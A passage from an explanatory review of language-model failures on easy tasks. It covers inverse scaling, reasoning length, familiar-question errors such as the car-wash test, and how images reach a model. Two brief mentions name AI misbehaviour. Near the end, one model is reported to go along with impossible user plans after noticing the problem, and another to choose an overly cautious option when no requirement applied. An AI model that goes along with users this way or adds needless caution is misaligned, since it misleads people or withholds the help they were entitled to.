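OpenAI gave the contest's organisers results for GPT-4, its 2023 model, on five of the tasks. According to McKenzie and colleagues, GPT-4 was almost perfect on Modus Tollens and Repetitive Algebra. It also did well on Into the Unknown, where the largest model in every earlier series had scored below 50%. Its results on Pattern Match Suppression were mixed, but still better than those of most large models, which had scored zero.

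OpenAI separately reported that accuracy on Hindsight Neglect fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again in GPT-3.5, then jumped to 100% in GPT-4.

The exception was Memo Trap, where GPT-4 did worse than random guessing and every GPT-3 model. McKenzie and colleagues also show it failing a question from Resisting Correction by correcting a spelling mistake in a sentence it should have copied. Both failures involve strong priors, as did PaLM's weakest recoveries.

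These results are harder to interpret than PaLM's. The organisers didn't know GPT-4's training compute and weren't sure whether it belonged in the same series as GPT-3. OpenAI may have changed the training data or trained the model to avoid such mistakes. The first-round winners were also public before GPT-4 came out. The jump on Hindsight Neglect shows that developers could fix the failure, but not that scale alone fixed it.

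### Opposite trends on different questions

A test's average score can hide opposite trends on different questions. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, looked for such trends in 56 models. They chose six multiple-choice tests on which accuracy stays almost flat over a wide range of scale and then rises sharply, a pattern that researchers call an emergent ability. One was MMLU, which has 14,042 questions on subjects from physics to world affairs.

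To detect changes that occur before a model's chosen answer changes, Wu and Lo used the score −(1 − p)², where p is the probability the model gives to the correct option, rescaled as in the contest. A model that is certain of the right answer scores 0, and one that spreads its probability evenly over four options scores about −0.56. They then divided the MMLU questions into ten groups by the average score of models below the scale at which accuracy starts to rise sharply.

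As models grew, performance on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while performance on the easiest rose, fell, and rose again. The opposite trends roughly cancelled out among smaller models, which would explain why overall accuracy barely changed. Overall accuracy began to rise sharply at about the scale where performance on the easy questions stopped getting worse.

Wu and Lo suggest that a distractor task explains the pattern on the hard questions. One MMLU question asks where, according to the second law of thermodynamics, heat *doesn't* flow from and to. The right answer is "cold to hot without external energy". Models trained with less than about 32 zettaFLOP gave it an average probability of 18%, the lowest of the four options. They gave 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right without the negation. Models failed in the same way on NeQA, but this MMLU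 question wasn't written to trick them.

For the easy questions, they propose an explanation called deep double descent, an effect researchers had already seen in other neural networks. As a model grows, it can at first become too sensitive to accidental features of its training data and make more errors on new data. A much larger model has many more ways to fit the same data, and its errors fall again.

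"Easy" here means easy for small models, even if people find the question hard. Wu and Lo's easiest group includes a question about roughly what share of Americans favoured the Social Security Act in 1935. The answer is 90%, and most people would have to guess. The small models may also have been guessing and happened to prefer the right answer.

Sorting the questions by difficulty may also create some of the pattern. The smallest models are close to guessing on most questions. A question lands in the hardest group because models below the threshold scored badly on it, often worse than chance, so that group's curve has to dip somewhere. If larger models later learn the answers, the curve becomes U-shaped. Similarly, some questions will enter the easiest group because small models guessed them correctly, and accuracy on that group may then fall. A cleaner test would sort the questions with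 one set of models and draw the curves with another.

Wu and Lo also used their finding to make forecasts, fitting separate curves to the easy and hard questions using only models below the threshold, then averaging the two. On MMLU, this method predicted the later rise, which a standard S-shaped curve missed. But they chose the type of curve to match shapes they had already seen. A forecast for a new task, made before anyone had tested the larger models, would be better evidence that reversals are predictable.

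### The contest tasks on newer models

No published study seems to have run all 11 of the contest's tasks on several sizes of a model from 2025 or 2026. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. They ran nine of the tasks, all except Sig Figs and Prompt Injection, on Claude Sonnet 4 and on OpenAI's o4-mini and o3. They varied how long each model reasoned, but did not compare different sizes of the same model.

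All three models scored above 98% on Modus Tollens, however long they reasoned. Most were close to perfect on Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra. Longer reasoning improved all three models' results on Resisting Correction and made little difference on NeQA and Into the Unknown. On Memo Trap, it helped o3 and o4-mini, but Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with extended reasoning than without it.

The good scores are encouraging, particularly on Modus Tollens, where PaLM's scores had swung between 0% and 100%. However, the organisers had released the questions by 2023, so good scores on new variants would be more convincing. Testers would also need to compare several model sizes from one series to find out whether larger models still do worse.

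Studies of other tests suggest that inverse scaling hasn't vanished. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports it on 7.7% of the benchmark problems it examined. Changing the prompt changed which models did better, so the paper attributes the larger models' failures to the prompt rather than to a lack of ability. Wei and colleagues found something similar when they added a solved example.

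*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) compares smaller and larger models from four families that take both images and text. It lists 13 kinds of question on which a larger model did worse than a smaller one in at least three families, and another 29 on which this happened in exactly two. Questions that require combining several views of a scene showed this reversal in all four. Some of the others, such as organic chemistry, are hard for most people, but the list also includes jigsaws, locating objects and recognising scenes. With so many comparisons, some reversals will happen by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation when the same kind of question shows a reversal in three or four families.

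## What did reasoning training fix, and when does longer reasoning hurt?

Most people can count the three r's in "strawberry" in a few seconds. This is harder for an LLM because it receives the word as tokens, which might be "straw" and "berry", and tokens don't show spelling. The model must have learned the spellings from other text. To answer at once, it must recall both spellings, count the r's in each, and add one and two, all in the computation for a single token. ChatGPT-4o failed in this way when it miscounted the r's in "barrier".

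A model that writes a chain of thought can spell the word out first and keep a running count:

s, t, r (1), a, w, b, e, r (2), r (3), y

Each step is now easy. The model writes the next letter, adds one to the last count if the letter is an r, and finally copies the last number as its answer. It can also check the result another way, for example by counting one r in "straw" and two in "berry".

Written steps help only if each one is reliable. If a model gets each of the ten letters right 99% of the time, the whole count is right 0.99^10, or about 90%, of the time. If a check then catches nine in ten wrong counts and the model recounts those, the error rate falls from about 10% to about 2%. Reasoning training can teach a model to write out steps and check the result, because both make a correct answer more likely.

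The same method works for arithmetic. To multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, a model can write 328 × 7 = 2,296, then 2,296 / 5 = 459.2, then 459.2 + 31 = 490.2. When McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 this problem in *Embers of Autoregression*, it answered 457.6. But it was right when they asked it to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which takes as many steps but appears in text far more often because it is the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

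### Errors that follow what is common

McCoy and colleagues argue that such differences come from the way models learn. A model trained mostly to predict the next word should do better when the right answer is likely text and when the task is common, even if neither should matter. They tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with eleven tasks. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% of the time when it was an unlikely one. It correctly counted 30 letters, but when there were 29 it also answered 30, which is more common in ordinary text.

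Another task was to decode a message by moving each letter a fixed number of places back in the alphabet. With a shift of 12, "Iqxx" becomes "Well". GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was likely text and 13% when it was unlikely. Its wrong answers could be fluent sentences, as when it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

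McCoy and colleagues chose tasks on which they expected the models to fail, so these percentages aren't typical error rates. Decoding a sentence by hand is simple but slow, so it only partly fits the definition of an easy task used here, and fits it less well than reversing a short list of words.

A year later, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model with reasoning training. It failed to decode 8% of the messages with the most likely answers, compared with 49% for GPT-4, and 53% of those with the least likely answers, compared with 87% for GPT-4. o1-preview made fewer mistakes in both groups, but a larger share of its mistakes were on unlikely answers.

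Accuracy improved most on rare versions of common tasks. Earlier models did much worse at forming an acronym from the second letter of each word than from the first, while o1-preview scored 99.9% and 100% on the two versions. But it still used far more tokens on the rare one. Perfect scores can also hide a difference that shows up on harder questions. When McCoy and colleagues asked o1-preview to sort words that all began with the letter i, it did substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse.

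They suggest two reasons the pattern survived. Each step in a chain of thought is predicted text, so the model may still drift towards likely words. It may also be more likely to follow a line of reasoning that leads to a more plausible answer. They couldn't test either explanation because OpenAI didn't show users the chain of thought, and they couldn't separate the effect of reasoning training from the other differences between o1-preview and GPT-4. Letting the model run a short program might help, since a program that shifts letters is unaffected by how likely the resulting sentence is.

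### School problems with an irrelevant detail

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that need only basic arithmetic. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of them into templates and produced 50 variants of each, with new names and numbers. They also made harder versions with one or two extra conditions, and a version called GSM-NoOp that adds a detail that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent for four of the 25 models they tested. Gemma2-27b is an open model from Google, and the last two models had reasoning training.

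| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-27b | 92.0 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

New names and numbers made little difference to these four models but lowered the scores of many smaller ones more. Mirzadeh and colleagues took the losses as a sign that models imitate solutions from their training data and can't reason logically. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models with a method that doesn't treat 50 variants of one problem as 50 independent problems. They found a statistically significant change in only eight. They also found that the new problems contained larger numbers than the originals. After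 they accounted for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight. One small model, phi-2, did about as well on the variants as on the originals when it wrote a program to do the calculation, which suggests that it had more trouble with arithmetic than with understanding the problem.

Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their result is not significant under a different statistical test, though they think the choice of test matters little to their main argument. The criticism is convincing for the version that changes names and numbers, but it doesn't apply to the other two versions, which Długosz and colleagues didn't retest and where the drops are much larger.

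Reasoning training seems to have helped most with the extra conditions. GPT-4o lost seven points when these were added to the original problems, while o1-preview lost only two. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes, $0.50 a minute up to the 25th, and $0.30 a minute after that, with 25% off any bill above $10. For a 60-minute call, a model can write down $6, $7.50 and $10.50 in its chain of thought, add them to get $24, and apply the discount to get $18. Every model in the study was asked to work step by step, so the difference isn't simply that some wrote steps and others didn't.

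The irrelevant detail was much harder to deal with. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of the kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Its arithmetic was correct, but it wrote a step saying that the small kiwis had to be subtracted. A chain of thought helps a model carry out a plan, but it doesn't guarantee that the plan answers the question. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant detail generally didn't help.

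Some of these questions are less clear than the one about kiwis. One asks how much more ten loaves at $9 cost than ten muffins at $3, "if we plan to donate" three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The intended answer is $60, but both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. Pupils learn that they usually need every number in a school problem, so some people would probably make the same mistake. Without human scores, it's hard to say how much of o1-preview's 23% error rate counts as failure on easy tasks.

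The newest model in these results is o1-preview, which OpenAI has since replaced several times. The closest evidence on later models comes from Gema and colleagues, who tested reasoning models from 2025 on GSM-IC, an older set of school math problems with irrelevant sentences. Accuracy was high and stayed high when the models reasoned for longer. This is encouraging, but GSM-IC has been public since 2023, so new problems in the style of GSM-NoOp would be a better test.

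### When more reasoning lowers accuracy

Gema and colleagues also wrote new tasks to test whether longer reasoning could make a model worse. The simplest starts with a statement that the model has, for example, an apple and an orange. One to five distracting passages follow, either statements about probabilities or pieces of Python code. The prompt ends with a question about how many fruits the model has, and the answer is always two.

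The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the controlled version, they told the model how much to reason, using instructions from "don't think" to "ultrathink" and, for most models, a token limit. In the natural version, they let the model decide, collected five answers to each question, and compared the shortest with the longest.

With the probability statements, Claude Opus 4's accuracy was almost perfect when it reasoned little or not at all, but fell to between 85% and 90% when it reasoned at length. With the Python code, its accuracy fell to about 80%. With five probability statements, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest. OpenAI's o3 was steadier, and in the controlled version with Python code it became more accurate as it reasoned longer.

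DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell more than Claude Opus 4's, but this is weaker evidence that longer reasoning causes errors. The drop appeared only in the natural version of the test, where the model chose how long to reason, and it may have written more because it was already on a wrong track. Claude Opus 4 also did worse in the controlled version, where the testers set the length, so there the extra reasoning (or the instruction to produce it) probably did cause errors.

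The reasoning chains suggest how this happens. Models often became distracted, considered the simple answer, and then returned to the distracting material. They tried to use all the information in the prompt, which is sensible for most exam questions but wrong for this one. With little room to reason, they had less chance to find a use for the irrelevant numbers.

A related set of prompts resembled famous puzzles. One mentions a room of people and the chance that two share a birthday, but the question is how many rooms there are. The answer is one, but models often recognised the birthday paradox and began a complicated calculation. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 again got worse with longer reasoning. o3 did better when Gema and colleagues added more distracting passages, apparently because these made the famous puzzle harder to recognise.

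Long reasoning can also go wrong in other ways, as two tasks that are not easy for people show. When predicting students' grades from their habits, Claude Opus 4 relied mostly on the best predictor, hours of study, when it reasoned less. With more reasoning, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions became worse. Including some students' real grades in the prompt largely corrected this. On logic puzzles with many clues, when models set their own reasoning length, their longest answers were less accurate than their shortest. They spent much of the extra length doubting deductions they had already made.

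Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to make long reasoning fail, so the results show that it can fail but not that it often does. The newest models they tested were Claude Opus 4 and o3, and nobody appears to have published a rerun on later models.

Studies of other tasks have found something similar. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, a 2025 paper on questions that depend on factual knowledge, reports that the benefit of extra reasoning levels off and can become negative. This is plausible, since a model that never learned a date usually can't work it out by thinking longer.

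The harm from longer reasoning also depends on training. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) tested models that take sound as input. Accuracy collapsed with longer reasoning in a model without reasoning training, and ordinary reasoning training did not make longer reasoning clearly helpful. When the training also rewarded good reasoning steps, accuracy rose with length to 76.5%. Adding a penalty for needless reasoning raised peak accuracy to 77.1%, with only about 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning. At least in that setting, changing the training removed the harm without changing how the model was built.

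### Easy puzzles and the dispute over hard ones

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, compared models with and without long reasoning on four puzzles of adjustable difficulty. They ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet both ways and paired DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which has the same underlying design but no long reasoning. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves.

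On the easiest puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. On the hardest, both kinds scored close to zero. Claude's reasoning chains help explain the result on easy puzzles, because it often found a correct solution early and then kept exploring wrong ones.

In part of their comparison, Shojaee and colleagues gave both kinds of model the same total number of tokens and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries is correct. This favours models that give short answers. Suppose one model uses 5,000 tokens per try and is right 95% of the time, while another uses 500 and is right 50% of the time. With 10,000 tokens, the first gets two tries and a pass@2 of 99.75%, while the second gets twenty tries and a pass@20 of more than 99.99%. A user who asks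 once would still much prefer the first. Shojaee and colleagues also report ordinary accuracy, and by that measure the models without long reasoning still did at least about as well on the easy puzzles. So the result shows wasted effort, but it is weaker evidence that reasoning caused new errors.

Most of the public argument was about the hardest puzzles. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, objects that the test did not separate reasoning from the ability to write out very long answers. A Tower of Hanoi with 13 disks takes at least 8,191 moves, and at about ten tokens per move, the list alone would exceed the models' 64,000-token limit. It also objects that some puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross a river under certain rules, which is impossible with a three-person boat once there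 are six or more pairs.

Shojaee and colleagues removed both groups of puzzles in a revised version, but they stand by their main finding. Models began to fail at the Tower of Hanoi with seven or eight disks, which takes 127 or 255 moves and fits easily within the limit. With eight disks, they typically made their first wrong move after about 40 moves. Most models failed at River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Giving the models the full method for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help.

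The reply answers the objection about output limits, but it doesn't show that the models lacked a method. A model that makes each move correctly 99% of the time will complete 255 moves without an error only about 8% of the time. When Shojaee and colleagues removed the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of tokens, it still failed at about the same point, so randomness isn't the main cause. But a model can make occasional slips without randomness, and most people would also make a mistake somewhere in 255 moves. The dispute is mainly about hard tasks, and neither objection affects the results on the easy puzzles.

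Output limits still complicate testing. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) found that Phi4-reasoning-plus often exceeded the maximum length even on moderately sized logic problems, so its answers were cut off or unreadable. A user would count this as a failure, but it doesn't show whether the model could have solved the problem with a higher limit.

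### Which outcome is most common?

Longer reasoning can correct a wrong answer, use more computation without changing the answer, or replace a right answer with a wrong one. The change in accuracy is the share of answers corrected minus the share spoiled, so a gain of ten points could mean that longer reasoning corrected 10% of the answers and spoiled none, or that it corrected 15% and spoiled 5%. Claude Opus 4's results on the fruit questions are unusually clear because it got almost all of them right with little reasoning. Longer reasoning had almost nothing to correct, so the drop in accuracy means that it spoiled at least roughly 10% to 15% of the answers.

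On text tasks that earlier models often got wrong, the most common outcome seems to be that reasoning models correct the errors. o1-preview made fewer mistakes than GPT-4 on tasks with unlikely answers and on rare versions of tasks. It also made fewer mistakes than GPT-4o on problems with extra conditions or an irrelevant detail. These comparisons are between different models, so some of the improvement may have come from other changes in training.

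On easy text questions, longer reasoning probably wastes effort more often than it corrects a mistake, because good models already answer most of these questions correctly without it. Gema and colleagues found that accuracy stayed high on four standard sets of arithmetic problems as reasoning grew longer, and they cite earlier work in which reasoning models wrote many more tokens on simple arithmetic for little gain. Even where longer reasoning helps, the returns diminish. *s1* (2025), which studied ways to control how long a model reasons, found that the gains eventually levelled off or the model filled its context window.

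New errors appear to be the least common of the three outcomes. The clearest cases come from questions that researchers wrote to provoke such errors, and some models were unaffected or improved on the same questions. This ranking is a judgement, because none of these studies measured all three outcomes on easy questions chosen without regard to model performance.

Testers could measure the effect of longer reasoning by giving one model the same questions several times at each reasoning length and recording which answers changed. They would also have to describe exactly how they added computation, because one longer chain, a vote among many separate chains and a search through partial solutions can fail in different ways, as *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out. A vote among short chains might correct occasional mistakes in counting letters without giving the model more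 time in any one chain to use an irrelevant number.

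## Do models still answer the familiar question instead of the one asked?

Models sometimes answer a familiar question that resembles the one asked, as they did when they mistook a question about the number of rooms for the birthday paradox. In an early example, Memo Trap, models completed a famous saying as usual despite being asked for a different ending. Researchers have since found similar errors in a family riddle, well-known logic puzzles and advice about errands.

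### A riddle about Alice

*Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) told models how many brothers and sisters a girl called Alice has, then asked how many sisters her brother has. If Alice has three brothers and six sisters, the answer is seven, because Alice is also her brother's sister.

Most of the models were right less than 20% of the time. GPT-4o did best, at 65%, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 43%. These are averages, and accuracy varied widely between versions of the question. GPT-4 was almost always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, but almost always wrong when she had four sisters and one brother, although the two questions are equally hard.

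Nezhurina and colleagues also asked how many siblings Alice has, how many brothers her sister has, and how many girls there are in total. Most models were right nearly every time, including some that had never solved the original. The question about girls is the most informative because it has the same answer as the original and requires the same addition. The models could count Alice as a girl and add one to the number of sisters, but on the original question they often failed to count her as her brother's sister. They may have been answering the easier question of how many sisters Alice has, though the swings don't prove this.

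Taking the most common of several answers wouldn't have fixed the problem, because on the hardest versions that answer was wrong. On versions of the riddle, two early reasoning models, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also did much better with some numbers than with others.

### Famous puzzles made trivial

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested the influence of familiar questions more directly. They made the answers to 97 well-known puzzles obvious by changing as little of the text as they could.

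One puzzle starts with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The task is to decide whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, because each meeting changes the difference between two colours by zero or three. For two colours to both reach zero, the difference between them has to be a multiple of three, and here the differences are two, two and four. Malek and colleagues changed the 13 to 15. Now each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, and all of them turn maroon.

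The table shows the percentage of puzzles that six of the ten models solved.

| Model | Original puzzles | Trivial versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6 | 59.8 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 |
| o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 |

All ten models did worse on the trivial versions, by between 13 points (o3) and 62 points (Gemini 1.5 Pro). Their written solutions suggest that they were drawing on the original puzzles. In 38 of its 97 answers to the trivial versions, o1 used assumptions or steps from the original puzzle. In 22 of those, it repeated the original solution almost exactly and got the answer wrong.

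To check whether the wording caused the errors, Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the trivial puzzles in new settings. For example, the chameleons became football fans who switch teams when they meet. All nine models tested this way did better on the rewritten versions, averaging 62%, compared with 52% when the wording was close to the famous puzzle. A single model's gain can be small (o3's is only about three questions), but all nine are unlikely to have improved by chance.

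These scores allow a rough estimate of how often memory misled each model. Suppose a model falls back on the famous answer on a share m of the trivial puzzles and gets those wrong, but otherwise answers correctly at a rate s. Then

accuracy with the familiar wording = (1 − m) × s

accuracy with new wording = s

GPT-4o scored 33% with the familiar wording and 52% with the new one, so m is 1 − 33/52, or about 37%. The same calculation gives 15% for o1 and 6% for o3. These figures are approximate, because rewriting may also have made some puzzles clearer. Still, the famous solution seems to have misled o3 much less often than it misled GPT-4o. o3 missed 20% of the rewritten puzzles, so most of its errors must have had another cause. Some puzzles may have been less obvious than Malek and colleagues intended.

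### The car wash

In February 2026, a Mastodon user asked four leading models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking. The question resembled ordinary questions about short trips, where walking is usually good advice, though it wasn't an altered version of a famous one.

Wunderlich ran his test of 53 models for Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one service. On the first run, 42 of them chose walking. He then asked each model ten more times. Only five chose driving every time, and 33 never did. GPT-5 was usually right, but the newer GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 never were.

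Some models were right for the wrong reason. On the first run, Perplexity's Sonar chose driving because walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. In the ten later runs, it gave the same argument but chose walking every time. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tried to measure how much the distance influences the answer compared with the goal. They studied six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, putting the car wash 100 metres away. They didn't let the models write out any reasoning. Instead, they calculated the probability of "walk" and "drive" as the final answer and combined the two into a score:

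s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score means that the model favours walking. The average scores ranged from 2.2, which makes walking about nine times as likely as driving, to 13.8, which makes driving extremely unlikely. Li and colleagues then replaced either the phrase about the distance or the phrase about the goal and measured the change in the score:

ratio = |change from replacing the distance| / |change from replacing the goal|

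This ratio should be close to zero for a model that understands the question. Someone who wants to wash their car has to drive it to the car wash, whether that is 100 metres or 100 kilometres away, but walking makes sense if the goal is to buy a coffee.

The first version of the paper reported ratios of 8.7 to 38 from the most drastic replacements, which changed 100 metres to 100 kilometres and washing the car to buying a coffee. With vaguer phrases, such as "not far from my home" and "take care of something", the ratios ranged from 1.2 to 19. A thousandfold change in distance isn't obviously comparable to a change of goal, so Li and colleagues now treat the ratio only as a sign of which phrase matters more. The distance mattered more than the goal in all six models with every type of replacement.

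They also varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared the car wash with a trip to a coffee shop. The models' preference for walking faded gradually with distance on both trips. Qwen3-32B, for example, began to favour driving at 2 kilometres for the car wash and at 5 kilometres for the coffee shop. The goal therefore mainly affected how far away the car wash had to be before the model recommended driving.

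Because the models couldn't reason first, these results show only their initial preference. Results on a single question also depend on how testers ask it. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model that Li and colleagues added later, preferred driving in all six of their wordings but chose it only once in ten tries in Wunderlich's test.

Writing down the goal before answering can help. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that a model that had to state the task first chose driving in 17 of 20 tries. In all 17 it had written that the car had to get to the car wash, while in the other three it had described the task as getting the person there. But in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 100 tries when it received these instructions alone, and in only none of 20 and six of 20 tries with two longer prompts that included them.

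### Is it a trick question?

According to Wunderlich, the most common objection to the car-wash test was that people would fail it too, and 28.5% of the people he had polled did choose walking. The question could also be called ambiguous, because it doesn't specify where the car is, and someone else might be bringing it. Asking whether to walk or drive also seems to imply that both are possible.

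This objection has some force. Li and colleagues left their own car-wash question out of a later test because it failed their checks with human raters. But they don't say which check it failed, and each question had a paired version, which might have been the problem instead.

But ambiguity doesn't explain most of the wrong answers. In Wunderlich's test, the answers in favour of walking typically gave as reasons that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel. They didn't mention that the car might already be there. Testing models on new questions whose answers people agree on would address the objection better.

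### Why new questions are needed

Opper has since polled more models on the original question. In *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 of 35 models chose walking and 12 chose driving. In a second poll with the same title, *I want to wash my car*, 28 of 44 votes were for walking. These polls don't show whether models are improving, because they mix recent models such as GPT-5.4 Mini, which chose walking, with older ones such as Llama 3.3.

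Even a clear improvement would be hard to interpret now that the question is famous. In another poll by Opper, Sonar Pro's answer was to take the car, and its explanation mentioned the "AI car wash test". The question may also have entered training data. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a technical report on two NVIDIA models, mentions a "widely shared short-distance travel puzzle" that turned up in training prompts in other languages, with 50 metres in place of 500. The report doesn't name the puzzle, but the description fits the car wash question. NVIDIA removed the copies it found, but other developers may not have. Changing the distance or translating the question is therefore not enough to make a fresh variant.

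Suppose a model remembers the answer to the famous question in a fraction m of its tries and works it out in the rest, getting a fraction s of those right. Its accuracy is then m + (1 − m) × s on the famous question, but just s on equally hard new questions. A score of 95% on the famous question could mean that the model always works out the answer and is right 95% of the time, or that it remembers the answer 90% of the time and gets half of the rest right. Distinguishing these cases requires new questions, on which the model would score 95% in the first case and 50% in the second.

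A test made of new questions can still mislead if the less convenient option is always right, since a model could score 100% by always recommending it. Li and colleagues therefore wrote CORE-100, a set of 100 pairs of everyday questions. In each pair, one question has an unstated requirement that rules out the convenient option. In the other, a few words are changed to remove that requirement, so the convenient option is best. They kept a pair only if at least four of five raters agreed on the answer to each question.

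In July 2026 they asked ten models every question seven times. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the models. The objects column covers the 16 questions most like the car wash question, in which something has to be at the destination.

| Model | An object has to be there | All unstated requirements | Requirement removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 100.0 | 81.6 |
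| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 99.3 | 83.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96 | 99.3 | 88.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47 | 91.6 | 69.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 28 | 80.4 | 60.6 |

In the ratings that Li and colleagues used to check the questions, people respected the requirement 96.5% of the time when it applied and wrongly acted on it 9.8% of the time when it didn't. These figures probably overstate how well people do, because the same ratings were used to choose which questions to keep in the test.

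The best models had clearly learned more than the answer to one famous question. Others still had trouble with questions about objects. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average. The original question can also understate a model's ability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never answered it correctly in Wunderlich's ten runs but got 69% of the new questions about objects right.

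*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* tested somewhat newer models on 1,145 prompts, each with an impossibility hidden among irrelevant numbers, such as a plan to refuel a battery-electric car at a petrol station. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised the problem and declined the task on only 54.8% of the prompts, and GPT-5.5 came second at 45.5%. We can't infer much about everyday use from these rates, because the researchers selected prompts that had fooled a strong reasoning model and reworded those that were too easy for it. They also counted an answer as a failure if the model noticed the problem but carried on anyway. GLM-5.1 did this on 44% of the prompts, so part of what looks like a lack of common sense may be a tendency to go along with the user.

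### What has changed since 2024

Some leading models now rarely answer the familiar question instead of the one asked, but others still do. On Malek and colleagues' trivial puzzles, the share of wrong answers fell from 80% for GPT-4o to 26% for o3, which came out about a year later. Nobody seems to have given several generations of models the same fresh questions about unstated requirements, so the size of any improvement on those questions is unknown. By July 2026, four of the ten models in CORE-100 got at least 96% of the questions about objects right, while GPT-5.4 got more than half wrong.

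The cause still looks like a strong prior, as in Memo Trap. With famous puzzles, the prior is the memory of a particular text, which seems to mislead newer models less often. The car wash question was new when models first failed it, so those failures can't have come from remembering it. They look more like a general habit of recommending walking for short trips. When Li and colleagues stated the requirement in the question, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 92% to 97% and Llama 4 Scout's from 80% to 97%. These models can usually apply the requirement when it is in the prompt, but they don't always infer it on their own.

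Li and colleagues' paired questions also show the opposite error. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed an unstated requirement, but when they removed the requirement, it still acted as if one applied in 18% of its answers. A general tendency to choose the more cautious option explains this error better than models having memorised "drive" from the car-wash question. Memorisation should make the error most common on questions about walking or driving to a place where an object is needed, but it was about as common with every other kind of requirement.

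## How well do models do on visual tasks that are easy for people?

The best models now get most short text questions right, but they are much further behind people on simple tasks with pictures. Most people can follow one line through a tangle or count the sheep inside a fence in well under a minute. On six tests of such skills from 2025 and 2026, people got about 90% or more right, and no model matched them overall.

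### How an image reaches the model

A language model works on tokens, so a system that accepts images must first turn them into something similar. It usually cuts the image into a grid of small squares, called patches. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 patches. A second neural network, the vision encoder, turns the patches into vectors, which are long lists of numbers representing what each part of the image contains. The system then converts these vectors to the format the language model uses for words and places them next to the words of the question.

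Models can lose visual detail at several points. Many systems shrink large images or merge neighbouring patches to save computation, so a thin line, or the steam above a mug in Humanity's First Exam, may vanish. The encoder may have learned from captioned pictures, and captions rarely mention the exact curve of a line. Even if the encoder's vectors contain the detail, the language model may not have learned to use it. A chain of thought can also lose detail because the model has to put what it sees into words, and "a line that curves left" describes many different lines.

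The vectors remain available while the model writes. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the system encodes the image only once, but that the model may still shift its attention between parts of it as it reasons. A person can also move their eyes to take in new detail.

### Six tests

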